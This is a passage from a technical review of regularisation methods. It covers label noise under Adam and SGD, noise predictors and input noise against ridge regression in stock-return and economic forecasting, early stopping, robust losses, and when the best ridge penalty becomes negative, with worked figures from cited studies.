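For f(x) = uvx, Adam's penalty is proportional to |u| + |v|. Its smallest value for a given product w = uv is proportional to √|w|, which favours sparse solutions more strongly than the lasso does. In the example with three inputs, the sum of √|w| over the coefficients is 1.89 for the minimum-norm solution and 1 for the sparse one.

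Li and colleagues tested the prediction on a diagonal linear network with 10,000 inputs, 50 of which had nonzero true coefficients. They trained it with label noise on increasing numbers of examples. With Adam, the test loss dropped suddenly towards zero at about 420 examples. With stochastic gradient descent it fell more gradually, but fewer than 1,000 examples were enough for both.

The shape of the penalty is a less certain explanation for the difference. Li and colleagues also tried versions of Adam that divide by the average squared gradient raised to a power q, with values of q from 0.01 to 0.9. Ordinary Adam has q = 0.5, and q = 0 gives stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The penalty on the coefficients is the sum of |w_j|^(1 − q), which is almost identical to the lasso penalty when q is small. Even a small positive q produced the same sudden drop, so something else about Adam's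 steps probably contributes.

The sparsity result also assumes that Adam finds the lowest value of the penalty, but the theory only identifies the points where Adam can converge. The penalty involves square roots, so it can have several local minima, and Adam may converge to one that isn't the lowest.

Adam did worse than stochastic gradient descent in matrix factorisation, where Li and colleagues trained linear networks with two and five layers to recover a low-rank matrix, again with label noise. Adam reached a lower sum of square roots, but a higher trace and test error. Minimising the trace favours low-rank solutions in this problem. The square-root penalty depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its weights, whereas the rank of the matrix does not.

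The analysis applies near a smooth surface of exact fits and requires Adam to average squared gradients over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². It does not cover weight decay, so it cannot be used to predict what label noise adds to AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay.

### Two-layer linear networks

Zhang and colleagues analysed a network in which each of m hidden units receives all the inputs. This arrangement is more common than a diagonal network, which keeps its inputs separate until the final sum. Unit k has an incoming weight vector w_k and one outgoing weight a_k, and the units have no activation function. The inputs are standard normal, and some linear function fits the clean labels exactly.

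The balance between layers follows the same rule as in the smallest example. One step changes ‖w_k‖² − a_k² by

η²e²(a_k²‖x‖² − (x'w_k)²),

where e is again the error on the noisy label. In a wide network the outgoing weights start out very small, so this change is usually negative. Label noise makes the outgoing weights swing back and forth around zero, and the incoming weights gradually shrink.

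Zhang and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, the network is in the lazy regime, where each hidden unit's incoming weights stay within 1/√m of their starting values and the network is almost linear in its weights. They prove that label noise moves every unit out of this regime within a number of steps proportional to √(log m)/(τ²η²√m). In the second, the incoming weights align with the true coefficient vector and the network converges to the true function.

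Their simulations showed both phases. When they switched the label noise on and off every 5,000 steps, the incoming weights shrank only while it was on. They also trained a wide residual network on 64 CIFAR-10 images. Without label noise, its loss followed that of a linearised copy. With label noise, the two losses moved apart, and the first-layer weights shrank noticeably.

In their main test on real images, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes through the data, redrawing wrong labels for 5%, 10% or 20% of the images at each step. At all three rates, test accuracy was around 1.5% higher than without label noise. The networks trained with noise also kept more of their accuracy after pruning, which suggests that they relied on fewer weights. None of the runs used weight decay or momentum, so the gain is over a network with no explicit penalty.

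The theory explains much less than this. It requires a learning rate of at most 1/C^96 for a sufficiently large constant C. Even C = 2 would limit the learning rate to about 10⁻²⁹, while the experiment used 0.1. The proof for the second phase also leaves out the label noise and uses plain gradient descent.

That phase also requires at least 1/η² examples, far more than the number of inputs. Since the clean labels contain no error, only one linear function then fits them, so there is no overfitting for the noise to prevent. The theorem therefore describes how the weights rearrange.

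The Hessian suggests that this limitation goes deeper than the proof. At an exact fit, the trace for this network is ‖a‖² times the average of ‖x‖², plus the average of ‖Wx‖², where a holds the outgoing weights and the rows of W are the incoming ones. For any function that fits the training data, the smallest possible trace is

2√(average of ‖x‖² × average of y²).

This value is the same for every such function, so the penalty alone does not favour one exact fit over another, even with fewer examples than inputs. Flatness leads to sparse coefficients in a diagonal network but not in a fully connected one, although both represent the same linear functions. The higher accuracy of ResNet-18 must depend on features that this linear model lacks.

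### Inputs with more noise than signal

Fresh label noise can also help a network that has not first fitted the training data exactly. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* proves this for a classification problem in which the labels are correct but most of each input is irrelevant. Every input has two patches. One contains a fixed signal vector multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, and the other contains random noise in d dimensions. A network can classify the training examples either by learning the signal or by memorising each example's noise patch.

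The signal-to-noise ratio here is the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The theorem covers ratios up to about 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The model is a two-layer convolutional network with squared ReLU activation and a fixed second layer.

Ordinary gradient descent makes the training loss arbitrarily low, but the test error stays at 0.24 or higher because the network has memorised the noise patches. When a small share of labels is flipped afresh at each step, the training loss never becomes small, but the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. This bound tends to zero as d grows relative to n².

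The difference arises because each noise patch belongs to one example, while all examples share the signal. Each time an example's label is flipped, the network partly loses what it has memorised about that example's noise patch, so memorisation levels off. The network keeps learning the signal because most labels are correct at any given step, and the effect of the flips on the signal largely averages out over the training set. This argument does not use the Hessian penalty.

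In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% label flips, ordinary gradient descent reached almost zero training loss but classified new examples poorly. With fresh label noise at every step, the training loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy kept improving. When the researchers varied the number of examples from 100 to 700 and the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.03 to 0.10, label noise gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range of settings than ordinary gradient descent did.

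These simulations used d = 2,000, but the theorem requires d to be at least of order n², which is 40,000 for 200 examples. The results are encouraging because they suggest that the method works beyond the range the theorem covers, but the theorem does not explain them.

The researchers also trained VGG-16 on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Training with label noise gave higher test accuracy than ordinary gradient descent at every level of image noise, and its advantage grew as the images became noisier. The theorem compares the same two methods. A suitable ridge penalty might also have limited the memorisation, and these results do not show whether it would have worked better than label noise.

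## Is adding noise better than ridge, early stopping or a robust loss?

Adding noise is not clearly better than any of these methods. In several studies, models trained with added noise predicted better than ridge regression, probably because the noise was equivalent to a stronger penalty than the one ridge used. When both have a suitable strength, ridge's error is about the same or lower, and ridge takes less computation and is easier to control. Early stopping, which ends training before the model has fully fitted its data, works much like ridge in linear regression. A robust loss is the better choice when a few labels are badly wrong and the model is too small to fit every label exactly.

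### Predicting stock returns

Goto and Yamada predicted one-year returns of US companies from 212 published predictors, such as the ratio of a company's book value to its market value. In an average year, about 169 of them had enough data. Each June they fitted a separate regression across as many as 1,000 companies, leaving out financial firms and the 300 largest non-financial firms. They averaged the coefficients over the previous 1, 3, 5 or 10 years and used these averages to predict the following year's returns. They tested the predictions from 1973 to 2023.

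They measured accuracy by out-of-sample R², the share of the variation in new returns that the predictions explain. It is negative if the predictions do worse than predicting the average return for every company. With 1,000 companies and ten years of coefficients, adding noise to the inputs and adding noise predictors both reached 2.42% at their best settings, averaged over 10 draws of the noise. Ridge with a cross-validated λ reached 2.15%.

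By their own conversion, input noise with standard deviation a = 2 and 1,000 companies amounts to a ridge penalty of λ = 4,000. But Goto and Yamada did not fit ridge with λ fixed at that value, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of noise from the effect of a stronger penalty. Their results with 1,000 companies suggest that the strength of the penalty matters most:

| Years averaged | Ridge, cross-validated | a = 1 (λ ≈ 1,000) | a = 2 (λ ≈ 4,000) | a = 3 (λ ≈ 9,000) | a = 5 (λ ≈ 25,000) |
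|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.54% | −9.10% | −2.86% | −0.71% | 0.69% |
| 3 | −0.89% | −0.86% | 0.94% | 1.35% | 1.37% |
| 5 | 0.69% | 0.74% | 1.73% | 1.83% | 1.50% |
| 10 | 2.15% | 2.18% | 2.42% | 2.14% | 1.55% |

Cross-validated ridge and noise with a = 1 give similar results in every row. We would expect this if cross-validation usually chose a λ of around 1,000. Only stronger noise does better than ridge, and the best noise level is higher when there are fewer years to average.

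Cross-validation could easily choose too small a λ here. Each regression uses a single year, so the held-out companies probably came from the same year as those used to fit it. Companies with similar characteristics tend to rise and fall together within a year, so the held-out returns are easier to predict than next year's, which favours a weaker penalty. Cross-validation within a year also doesn't account for how many years of coefficients the analyst will average.

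Adding a fixed amount of noise also gives a steadier penalty than cross-validated ridge, whose λ can change from year to year. With one-year windows, the ridge coefficient on the book-to-market ratio swung widely and often changed sign, while the coefficient with 5,000 noise predictors stayed small and stable. A large, fixed ridge penalty should have a similar effect.

The comparison also favours noise because Goto and Yamada tried five strengths of input noise and five numbers of noise predictors on the test period itself, whereas λ for ridge was chosen without the test data. The R² of 2.42% for noise is therefore the best of ten test results. Goto and Yamada take the square root of R² to get the correlation between predicted and actual returns, which is 0.156 for the best noise result and 0.147 for ridge.

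They added no noise to the returns, which are the labels in this problem, so the improvement is not evidence that label noise helps.

### Forecasting inflation, growth and share prices

Liao and colleagues tested noise predictors on three economic forecasting problems, averaging 50 draws each time. For inflation and growth, the table shows mean squared error (lower is better). For the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the return on a safe investment, it shows out-of-sample R² (higher is better).

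| Forecast | Real predictors | Noise predictors | Result with noise | Result with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation | 102 | 424 | 0.982 | 1.102 |
| GDP growth across countries | 60 | 336 | 0.940 | 1.193 |
| Equity premium, annual | 15 | 985 | 1.81% | −11.92% |
| Equity premium, quarterly | 15 | 3,985 | 1.08% | −2.29% |
| Equity premium, monthly | 15 | 11,985 | 0.37% | −1.59% |

Adding noise predictors can beat ridge by a large margin simply because the ridge penalty is much too weak, as it was in forecasts of the annual equity premium. Each forecast used only 20 observations. If the original predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, adding 985 noise predictors multiplies the original predictors' coefficients by about 20/(20 + 985), or 0.02. The forecast is then close to the historical average, and ridge with λ near 985 should give nearly the same forecast.

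Liao and colleagues also tuned the two methods differently. For inflation and the equity premium, they chose the number of noise predictors by forecasting later periods from earlier data. They chose λ by five-fold cross-validation, which in its usual form lets later observations help predict earlier ones.

In their simulations, with 100 examples and 200 or 300 informative predictors, errors were slightly lower with noise than with ridge. The labels and predictors depended on four hidden factors. When these were equally strong, the errors were 2.15 with noise and 2.17 with ridge for 200 predictors, and 2.40 and 2.41 for 300. When the factors differed in strength, the errors were 2.85 and 2.93 for 200 predictors, and 3.32 and 3.41 for 300.

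A single ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients of strong factors less than those of weak ones, since its shrinkage factor s²/(s² + λ) is closer to one in strong directions. Liao and colleagues believe it cannot do this, and they think noise does better with unequal factors because it shrinks the strong ones less.

Averaging over many draws also makes noise predictors almost the same as ridge. By a standard approximation for large random matrices, the average of (XX' + ZZ')⁻¹ over draws of q noise predictors is close to (XX' + λI)⁻¹, where λ solves

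λ = q/(1 + trace((XX' + λI)⁻¹)).

This λ is always between q − n and q, so with 1,000 examples and 5,000 noise predictors, the averaged fit is approximately a ridge fit with a single λ between 4,000 and 5,000. The small differences in the simulations could come from chance or from the tuning, which used leave-one-out cross-validation for noise and ten-fold for ridge.

Liao and colleagues also prove that, with enough noise predictors, forecasts become as accurate as if the forecaster knew the hidden factors. They prove that regression on the informative predictors alone does not reach this accuracy when the number of informative predictors grows in proportion to the number of examples. But that regression has no penalty, so the theorem shows only that adding noise can be better than no regularisation, not that it is better than ridge.

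### Combining noise with ridge

If noise and ridge had different effects, using both should be better than using either alone. Hellkvist, Özçelikkale and Ahlén tested this for noise predictors, which they call fake features, in *Regularization Trade-offs with Fake Features*. They simulated 200 examples whose labels depended on 200 inputs, and left half of those inputs out of the model. The coefficients on each half had a squared length of 100, and the label error had a variance of 100. The omitted inputs act as further label error, as in the double descent formula, and bring the total variance to 200.

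The table applies the earlier formulas to this set-up. It leaves out the error that no fit of this model can avoid, which comes from noise in the new labels and from the omitted inputs.

| Fake features | Error without ridge | Best λ | Error with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 202 | 200 | 56 |
| 100 | infinite | 400 | 73 |
| 500 | 167 | 1,200 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 104 | 10,200 | 99 |

Without ridge, adding 5,000 fake features halves the error, but it is still slightly above the 100 that predicting zero would give. With the best ridge penalty, adding any number of fake features makes the model worse. In simulations by Hellkvist and colleagues, adding many fake features also made up for a ridge penalty that was too small, but when the penalty was large enough, the error was lowest with as few fake features as possible.

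The best λ rises with the number of fake features because ridge must also shrink their coefficients. Fake features with a fixed variance are therefore a poor addition to a tunable ridge penalty.

Li and Sonthalia (2023), in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent*, studied input noise and ridge together in a denoising problem, where a linear model must recover a clean signal from noisy inputs. The signal varies along a single direction. When they fixed the ridge penalty and chose the best noise level for each ratio of inputs to examples, the test error still showed double descent.

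A search over both settings at once selected the cleanest training data allowed and left all the regularisation to ridge, and the error no longer had a peak. This supports ridge over input noise, but the inputs in this problem are noisy at test time too, whereas in ordinary regression an analyst adds noise only during training.

The same study shows that ridge also needs tuning. A fixed penalty λ moved the peak in error to where the ratio of inputs to examples was 1/(1 + λ), but didn't remove it. At λ = 1, for example, the error peaked with half as many inputs as examples, well below the usual interpolation threshold.

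### How well tuned ridge works

The proof by Nakkiran and colleagues that tuned ridge has no peak for uncorrelated normal inputs of equal variance rests on a simple formula. At the best λ, the expected error on clean test labels is the average, over possible training inputs, of a sum of terms

σ²/(s² + λ),

one for each direction. Adding an example never lowers a singular value, and the best λ stays the same, so no term can rise.

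This does not hold for all data. In their counterexample, 98% of examples contain only the first of two inputs and always have the label 1. The other 2% contain only the second input and have a label of +20 or −20 at random. With the best λ for each sample size, the expected error rises from less than 8.157 with one example to more than 8.179 with two. The first input needs little or no penalty and the second needs a large one, but the same λ applies to both. The increase is only about 0.3%, so the counterexample matters more for the theorem's scope than in practice.

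Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that tuned ridge removes the peak for normally distributed inputs with unequal variances. In one simulation with 15 inputs of variance 10 and 15 of variance 1, the error without a penalty had two peaks as the number of examples grew, while the error with the best λ had none.

They also trained five-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. As the networks got wider, test error showed double descent without weight decay, but fell almost steadily with the best weight decay for each width. The best strength varied with width, so an analyst who keeps the same weight decay while enlarging a network may still see a peak.

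Choosing λ can be difficult because the test error may have more than one minimum. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, found that the error can fall, rise and fall again as the penalty gets weaker. In linear regression, this happens because each direction has its own best λ, equal to σ² divided by the squared true coefficient. The test error adds up U-shaped curves with minima in different places, so it can have several minima.

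One of their examples has two uncorrelated inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 0.15 and true coefficients of 1.5 and 10. For 100 examples and a label error variance of 200, their approximate formula gives these errors on clean test labels:

| λ | Infinite | 70 | 17 | 2.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | 4.50 | 3.19 | 3.29 | 2.98 | 4.00 |

A search that starts with a strong penalty and stops when the error begins to rise would choose λ = 70 and miss the better value of 2.5. Giving each input its own best penalty, 89 for the first and 2 for the second, lowers the error to 2.12.

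Yilmaz and Heckel found similar curves for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. A five-layer network reached about the same low test error at two strengths of weight decay, one in the usual range and one much larger. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. In a two-layer network trained on simulated data, penalising the second layer more strongly than the first removed the extra rise and lowered the minimum error.

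These results are consistent with the theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues, which compares models after choosing the best λ for each. They mean that the search for λ should cover a wide range.

### Early stopping as approximate ridge

Suppose we fit a linear regression by gradient descent on ½‖y − Xβ‖², starting from zero with a small learning rate η. Along a direction with singular value s, each step removes a share ηs² of the remaining distance to the least-squares coefficient. After t steps, the coefficient is the least-squares one times

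1 − (1 − ηs²)^t ≈ 1 − exp(−ηts²).

Ridge multiplies it by s²/(s² + λ) instead. Both factors are near one in strong directions. In weak directions they are approximately ηts² and s²/λ, which are equal when

λ = 1/(ηt).

Training for longer therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty. In the earlier example, the data had a strong direction (s = 10) and a weak one (s = 1), and the ridge penalty was λ = 4. The matching stopping time is ηt = 0.25, which gives factors of 1.00 and 0.22, compared with 0.96 and 0.20 for ridge. The total squared error of the coefficients is 0.21 with either method.

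Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that ridge can never do much better than early stopping. If training time equals 1/λ and the steps are infinitely small, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for every λ and any set of inputs.

Early stopping does not match ridge exactly, because it corresponds to a different penalty in each direction. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) shows that this equivalence holds for general data and learning rates. In the example above, the penalty is about 3.5 in the weak direction and almost zero in the strong one. Gradient descent would need a different learning rate in each direction to reproduce ordinary ridge exactly.

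Early stopping limits the damage from label noise because gradient descent learns the strong directions first. The true relation often lies mainly in those directions, while random errors affect all directions equally. Suppose the data have 10 directions with s = 10 and 40 with s = 1, and the label error has variance 1. If training runs to the end, the noise adds 40.1 to the expected squared error of the coefficients. If it stops at ηt = 0.05, the coefficients have reached 99% of their final values in the strong directions but only 5% in the weak ones, and the noise adds only 0.19. However, the model also misses most of any true relation in the weak directions.

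In neural networks, early stopping and weight decay can complement each other. Yilmaz and Heckel trained the five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and found that using both gave a much lower test error than using either alone. Early stopping removed the double descent in penalty strength, and tuned weight decay removed the double descent over training time. The two are not interchangeable, because in the two-layer network test error showed double descent as the penalty weakened but not as training continued.

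Analysts usually decide when to stop training by measuring error on held-out data, whose labels may also be noisy. If that noise has mean zero, it adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error, so on average it does not change the best stopping time.

### When a robust loss is better

Ridge and early stopping restrain the coefficients, whereas a robust loss limits the influence of each label. Suppose we estimate an average from 50 labels with normally distributed error of variance 1, and someone adds 100 to one label. This raises the least-squares estimate by 2. With the Huber loss at a common threshold of 1.345, the wrong label has no more influence than one with an error of 1.345, and the estimate rises by only about 0.03. A ridge penalty would pull the estimate towards zero, which would correct the mistake only by chance.

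If no labels are badly wrong and the errors are normally distributed, the Huber loss at this threshold gives an estimate with about 5% more variance than least squares. It also stops protecting against badly wrong labels once a model can fit every label exactly, as in Werner's experiments.

Unlike a robust loss, adding noise to the labels does not reduce the influence of a wrong label, and the new errors add variance. An analyst who expects both a few bad labels and unstable coefficients can combine a robust loss with a ridge penalty.

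### Control and cost

Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, compared explicit penalties with early stopping, input noise and changes in network size. Although Bishop had shown that weak input noise is equivalent to a penalty, the paper recommends an explicit penalty for most applications. It gives these reasons:

- Training on a fixed set of noisy copies takes much more computation. Bishop's own test used ten copies of each example.
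- The result of early stopping depends on the random starting weights and on the settings of the training algorithm.
- A penalty strength can vary continuously, which makes it easier to tune than the number of hidden units. Bayesian methods can even choose it without separate validation data.
- Real problems often need several penalties of different strengths, which the other methods cannot easily reproduce.
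- A penalty can include prior knowledge, for example that moving a handwritten character does not change which character it is.

The argument about computation is weaker for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, because new noise can be drawn at every step with almost no extra computation. The argument about prior knowledge can also support altering the data, because shifting an image is usually easier than writing a penalty for sensitivity to shifts.

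In linear regression, adding noise still takes more computation than ridge. For one year of the stock data, ridge needs a Gram matrix for 169 predictors and 1,000 companies, which takes about 29 million multiplications. With 5,000 noise predictors and 10 draws, the corresponding matrices take about 50 billion. A modern computer can do either quickly, but one ridge fit could closely approximate the result of the extra work.

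Noise predictors are also harder to control, because adding too few can be worse than adding none. Goto and Yamada fitted models using only measures of how cheap or expensive a share is, with at most 17 such measures. With 1,000 companies and ten years of coefficients, ridge had an R² of 0.37%. Adding 1,000 noise predictors put the model close to the interpolation threshold and gave an R² of −1.58%, while adding 5,000 gave 0.78%. Increasing λ in ridge does not cross such a threshold.

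The extra columns must also be unrelated to the data. Liao and colleagues show that adding past values of a time series does not have the same effect as adding noise predictors. Each additional past value leaves one fewer training example, and the minimum-norm forecast from p past values of a series of length T is identical to the forecast from T − p past values. With 100 observations, a model with 70 past values makes the same forecast as one with 30.

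## Can noise already in the data make a ridge penalty harmful?

Yes, if the noise already shrinks the coefficients more than is best for prediction. Any positive ridge penalty then makes the predictions worse, and the best penalty is zero or negative. Noise observations can cause this, and so can many inputs that vary little and hardly affect the labels. More additive label noise, by contrast, makes the best penalty larger.

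### Over-shrinkage and negative penalties

For the earlier data with a strong direction (s = 10) and a weak one (s = 1), the best λ was 4. If noise in the data already adds 10 to the diagonal of the Gram matrix, the total squared error of the coefficients is 0.225 with no ridge penalty. Adding the usual λ = 4 raises the total penalty to 14 and the error to 0.234. Using λ = −6 instead lowers the total penalty to 4 and the error to 0.210.

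A negative λ subtracts |λ| from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. This multiplies each least-squares coefficient by s²/(s² − |λ|), which is greater than one. In the same data without the noise, λ = −0.5 would multiply the strong coefficient by 1.005 and the weak one by 2. As |λ| approaches the smallest s², the weakest coefficient grows without limit.

With at least as many examples as inputs, the ridge objective therefore has a unique minimum only if |λ| is smaller than the smallest s². With more inputs than examples, a negative penalty leaves the objective with no minimum, because it keeps falling as the coefficients grow along directions in which the training inputs do not vary. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, explain that the formula X'(XX' + λI)⁻¹y still gives a sensible estimate as long as |λ| is smaller than the smallest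 nonzero s². The formula sets the coefficients along those directions to zero.

### High-dimensional data that need no penalty

Kobak and colleagues noticed the problem in data on 64 rats, with the activity of 3,116 genes as inputs and ten chemical measurements from the liver as labels. They fitted a separate ridge regression for each measurement and chose λ by ten-fold cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error had a clear minimum at a positive λ, and much smaller penalties led to overfitting. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest λ they tried was best for five of the ten measurements, and for four others the error near λ = 0 was close to the minimum.

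These results show that a penalty can be unnecessary, but the test covered only positive values, so it could not show whether a negative penalty would have been better.

Kobak and colleagues tried negative values of λ on MNIST. They turned the pixels into 2,000 random features and trained on 64 images to predict the value of the digit. Over 100 training sets, the smallest s² varied widely and was once as low as 40. In the 80 sets where it was above 100, the average error was lowest at λ ≈ −80. In the other 20, the error became extremely large as λ approached minus the smallest s². A negative penalty that works well for most training sets can therefore produce very large errors for a few.

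### Why low-variance directions over-shrink the signal

To explain these results, Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 examples with p inputs, each with variance 1.1 and a covariance of 0.1 with every other input. The true signal had variance 10, and the label error had variance 1. Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model, because the inputs vary much more along one direction than along any other. With 1,000 inputs, the variance is 101 along the direction in which all the inputs rise together and 1 along each of the other 999. All the inputs had the same true coefficient, so the true coefficient vector points exactly along the high-variance direction.

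The best λ was positive for 50, 75 and 150 inputs. It became negative at about 600 inputs and reached −150 at 1,000. If the 1,000 inputs had been uncorrelated, the best λ would have been 100.

The 999 low-variance directions contain no signal, so they act like noise predictors. Together they add about 999 to the diagonal of XX', which is roughly a ridge penalty of 999 on the coefficient of the strong direction. Over 64 examples, the squared singular value along that direction is about 64 × 101 = 6,464, so the minimum-norm estimator multiplies the coefficient by about 6,464/(6,464 + 999), or 0.87. Without the other 999 directions, the coefficient would need a penalty of only about 10.

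A λ of −150 raises the factor only to about 0.88. A more negative λ would reduce the shrinkage further, but it would also enlarge the coefficients along the 999 other directions, which mostly fit label error. A standard approximation for large random matrices reproduces the minimum at −150 and shows how much is at stake:

| λ | 100 | 0 | −150 | −250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected test error | 1.277 | 1.257 | 1.243 | 1.253 |

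No method can get the error below 1, the variance of the label error, so the negative penalty removes about 5% of the avoidable error. Using no penalty works almost as well.

In the simulation, the signal lines up perfectly with the high-variance direction, which never happens in real data. Kobak and colleagues argue that approximate alignment is common, because regression on only the few highest-variance directions works well on many datasets with far more inputs than examples.

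Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, proved a more general result for large models with more inputs than examples. Without label noise, the best penalty is negative if the true coefficients tend to be larger along directions in which the inputs vary more, and positive if they tend to be larger along directions in which the inputs vary less.

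### A rule for noise observations

Ullah and Welsh found that noise observations can make the best penalty negative even with few, uncorrelated inputs. As explained earlier, m noise rows with labels of zero and independent inputs W of variance 1 add W'W to the Gram matrix, which acts roughly like a ridge penalty of m. An explicit penalty λ brings the total to λ + m. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the best total is pσ²/‖β‖², so the best explicit penalty is approximately

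λ = pσ²/‖β‖² − m.

With 30 inputs, σ² = 0.25, ‖β‖² = 1 and 100 noise rows, this gives 7.5 − 100 = −92.5.

Like the earlier approximation, the rule needs many more rows than inputs, so that the difference between W'W and mI is small relative to the whole Gram matrix. In the example, the smallest squared singular value of a dataset with n rows is roughly (√n − √30)², which exceeds 92.5 only when n is above about 228. With fewer than about 128 genuine rows, the recommended penalty would usually be outside the permitted range.

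Even with 500 genuine rows, the rule goes somewhat too far. The same approximation as before gives these errors on clean test labels:

| Explicit penalty | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 7.5 (best without noise rows) | 0.049 |
| 0 | 0.046 |
| −75 (approximately the best) | 0.027 |
| −92.5 (the rule) | 0.029 |

The rule ignores the random variation in W'W, which a negative penalty magnifies, but the rule still removes over a third of the error. If the analyst can identify the noise rows, deleting them would work better, since least squares on the 500 genuine rows has an error of 0.016.

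In simulations with 30 inputs and a strong signal, Ullah and Welsh found that the best penalty was negative when there were many noise rows. They averaged 500 trials for each combination of genuine and noise rows.

The rule does not apply to noise predictors. If the real inputs and the noise predictors are all uncorrelated and have variance 1, adding noise predictors raises the best penalty, just as adding fake features did. Noise predictors make the best penalty negative only in other settings, such as the spiked model, where the signal lies in a direction with much more variance than the noise.

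### When the best penalty must be positive

If the labels contain some random error and new examples come from the same source as the training data, theory guarantees a positive best penalty in three situations:

- **More examples than inputs.** Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some positive λ gives more accurate coefficients than least squares, provided that the Gram matrix has an inverse. Least squares has no bias, so a small penalty adds squared bias in proportion to λ² but reduces variance in proportion to λ. For a small enough λ, the reduction is larger. Patil and colleagues show for large samples that a negative penalty cannot be the best in this case.
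- **Uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.** The best penalty is pσ²/‖β‖², whatever the number of examples.
- **True coefficients with no preferred direction.** If the coefficients are random, with mean zero and equal variances, and are uncorrelated with one another, the best λ is the error variance divided by the variance of a coefficient. Patil and colleagues show that this remains true when the inputs of new examples have a different covariance from those in training.

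The rat data and the spiked model meet none of these conditions. Both have more inputs than examples, and the minimum-norm estimator is already biased at λ = 0, so Hoerl and Kennard's argument does not apply.

Noise observations are harder to explain, because the example with 600 rows has more examples than inputs, and its inputs are uncorrelated. It is an exception because the training data and new examples come from different sources. A sixth of the training labels are unrelated to their inputs, so the average relation in the training data has coefficients of 5/6 β, while genuine new examples follow β. Patil and colleagues prove that such a mismatch can make a negative penalty the best choice, even with uncorrelated inputs and more examples than inputs. In one of their illustrations, the true coefficients are twice as large for new examples as for training examples.

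This also makes over-shrinkage from noise rows hard to detect. In ordinary cross-validation, the held-out data contain the same share of noise rows as the training data, so coefficients near 5/6 β predict them best. The analyst needs validation data without noise rows to see that a negative penalty would help.

### *A Ridge Too Far*

Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, study a different cause of over-shrinkage. They consider small datasets whose inputs an analyst has already compressed into a few variables, and where part of the signal lies in low-variance directions. Ridge shrinks those directions most, so too large a penalty removes useful signal.

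Their method starts from a positive baseline penalty and adds an adjustment that may be negative. It chooses the adjustment that minimises training error plus a term that grows with the model's effective number of parameters, assuming that the variance of the label error is known. The search keeps the total penalty above zero, so a negative adjustment weakens the ridge penalty, but the coefficients still shrink.

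In one experiment, Kim and Oh did make the total penalty negative. They divide the squared error by the number of examples, so their penalties are on a smaller scale than those above.

| Total penalty | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.0053 | −0.0127 | −0.018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.1545 | 0.1477 | 0.1499 | 0.1521 | 0.1736 | 0.4768 |

A small positive penalty gave the lowest error. The error more than tripled as the penalty approached its lower limit of about −0.021, where the estimate stops being well defined. This agrees with the guarantee for data with more examples than inputs.

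Kim and Oh's largest gains come from an experiment that paired inputs from real datasets with simulated labels. Allowing negative adjustments lowered the typical prediction error by 7% to 50%. However, the competing method could only keep or increase the baseline penalty, so the gains show that the baseline penalty was too strong. Ordinary ridge regression, tuned over all positive values of λ, could have chosen the same penalties. Kim and Oh acknowledge that they controlled where the signal lay and that their theory covers only linear models with a squared penalty.

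### Why label noise calls for a larger penalty

Additive label noise cannot cause over-shrinkage, because it changes neither the Gram matrix nor the average fit. It does change the best penalty, and always in the direction that the formula pσ²/‖β‖² shows for uncorrelated inputs. For a given λ, the expected error on clean test labels is

B(λ) + σ²V(λ),

where B is the squared bias, which does not depend on the label noise, and σ²V is the variance. V falls as λ rises, even when λ is negative, because each direction contributes to V in proportion to s²/(s² + λ)². More label noise gives more weight to V, and the minimum moves towards larger λ.

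The proof takes only a few lines. Let λ₁ be the best penalty at noise variance σ₁², and λ₂ the best at a higher variance σ₂². Each has the lowest error at its own noise level, so

B(λ₁) + σ₁²V(λ₁) ≤ B(λ₂) + σ₁²V(λ₂),

B(λ₂) + σ₂²V(λ₂) ≤ B(λ₁) + σ₂²V(λ₁).

Adding the two inequalities cancels B and leaves (σ₂² − σ₁²)(V(λ₂) − V(λ₁)) ≤ 0. So V(λ₂) is no larger than V(λ₁). Since V falls as λ rises, λ₂ is at least as large as λ₁.

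The spiked model with 1,000 inputs shows how strong this effect can be. Keeping the signal the same and adding label noise changes the best penalty, according to the earlier approximation, as follows:

| Variance of label error | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best λ | −150 | about 0 | about 100 |

Wu and Xu likewise conclude that when the best penalty is negative, enough label noise makes it positive. In Kim and Oh's results, when most of the signal was in low-variance directions, the best total penalty also rose, from 0.004 to 0.052, as the standard deviation of the label error increased from 0.15 to 0.5.
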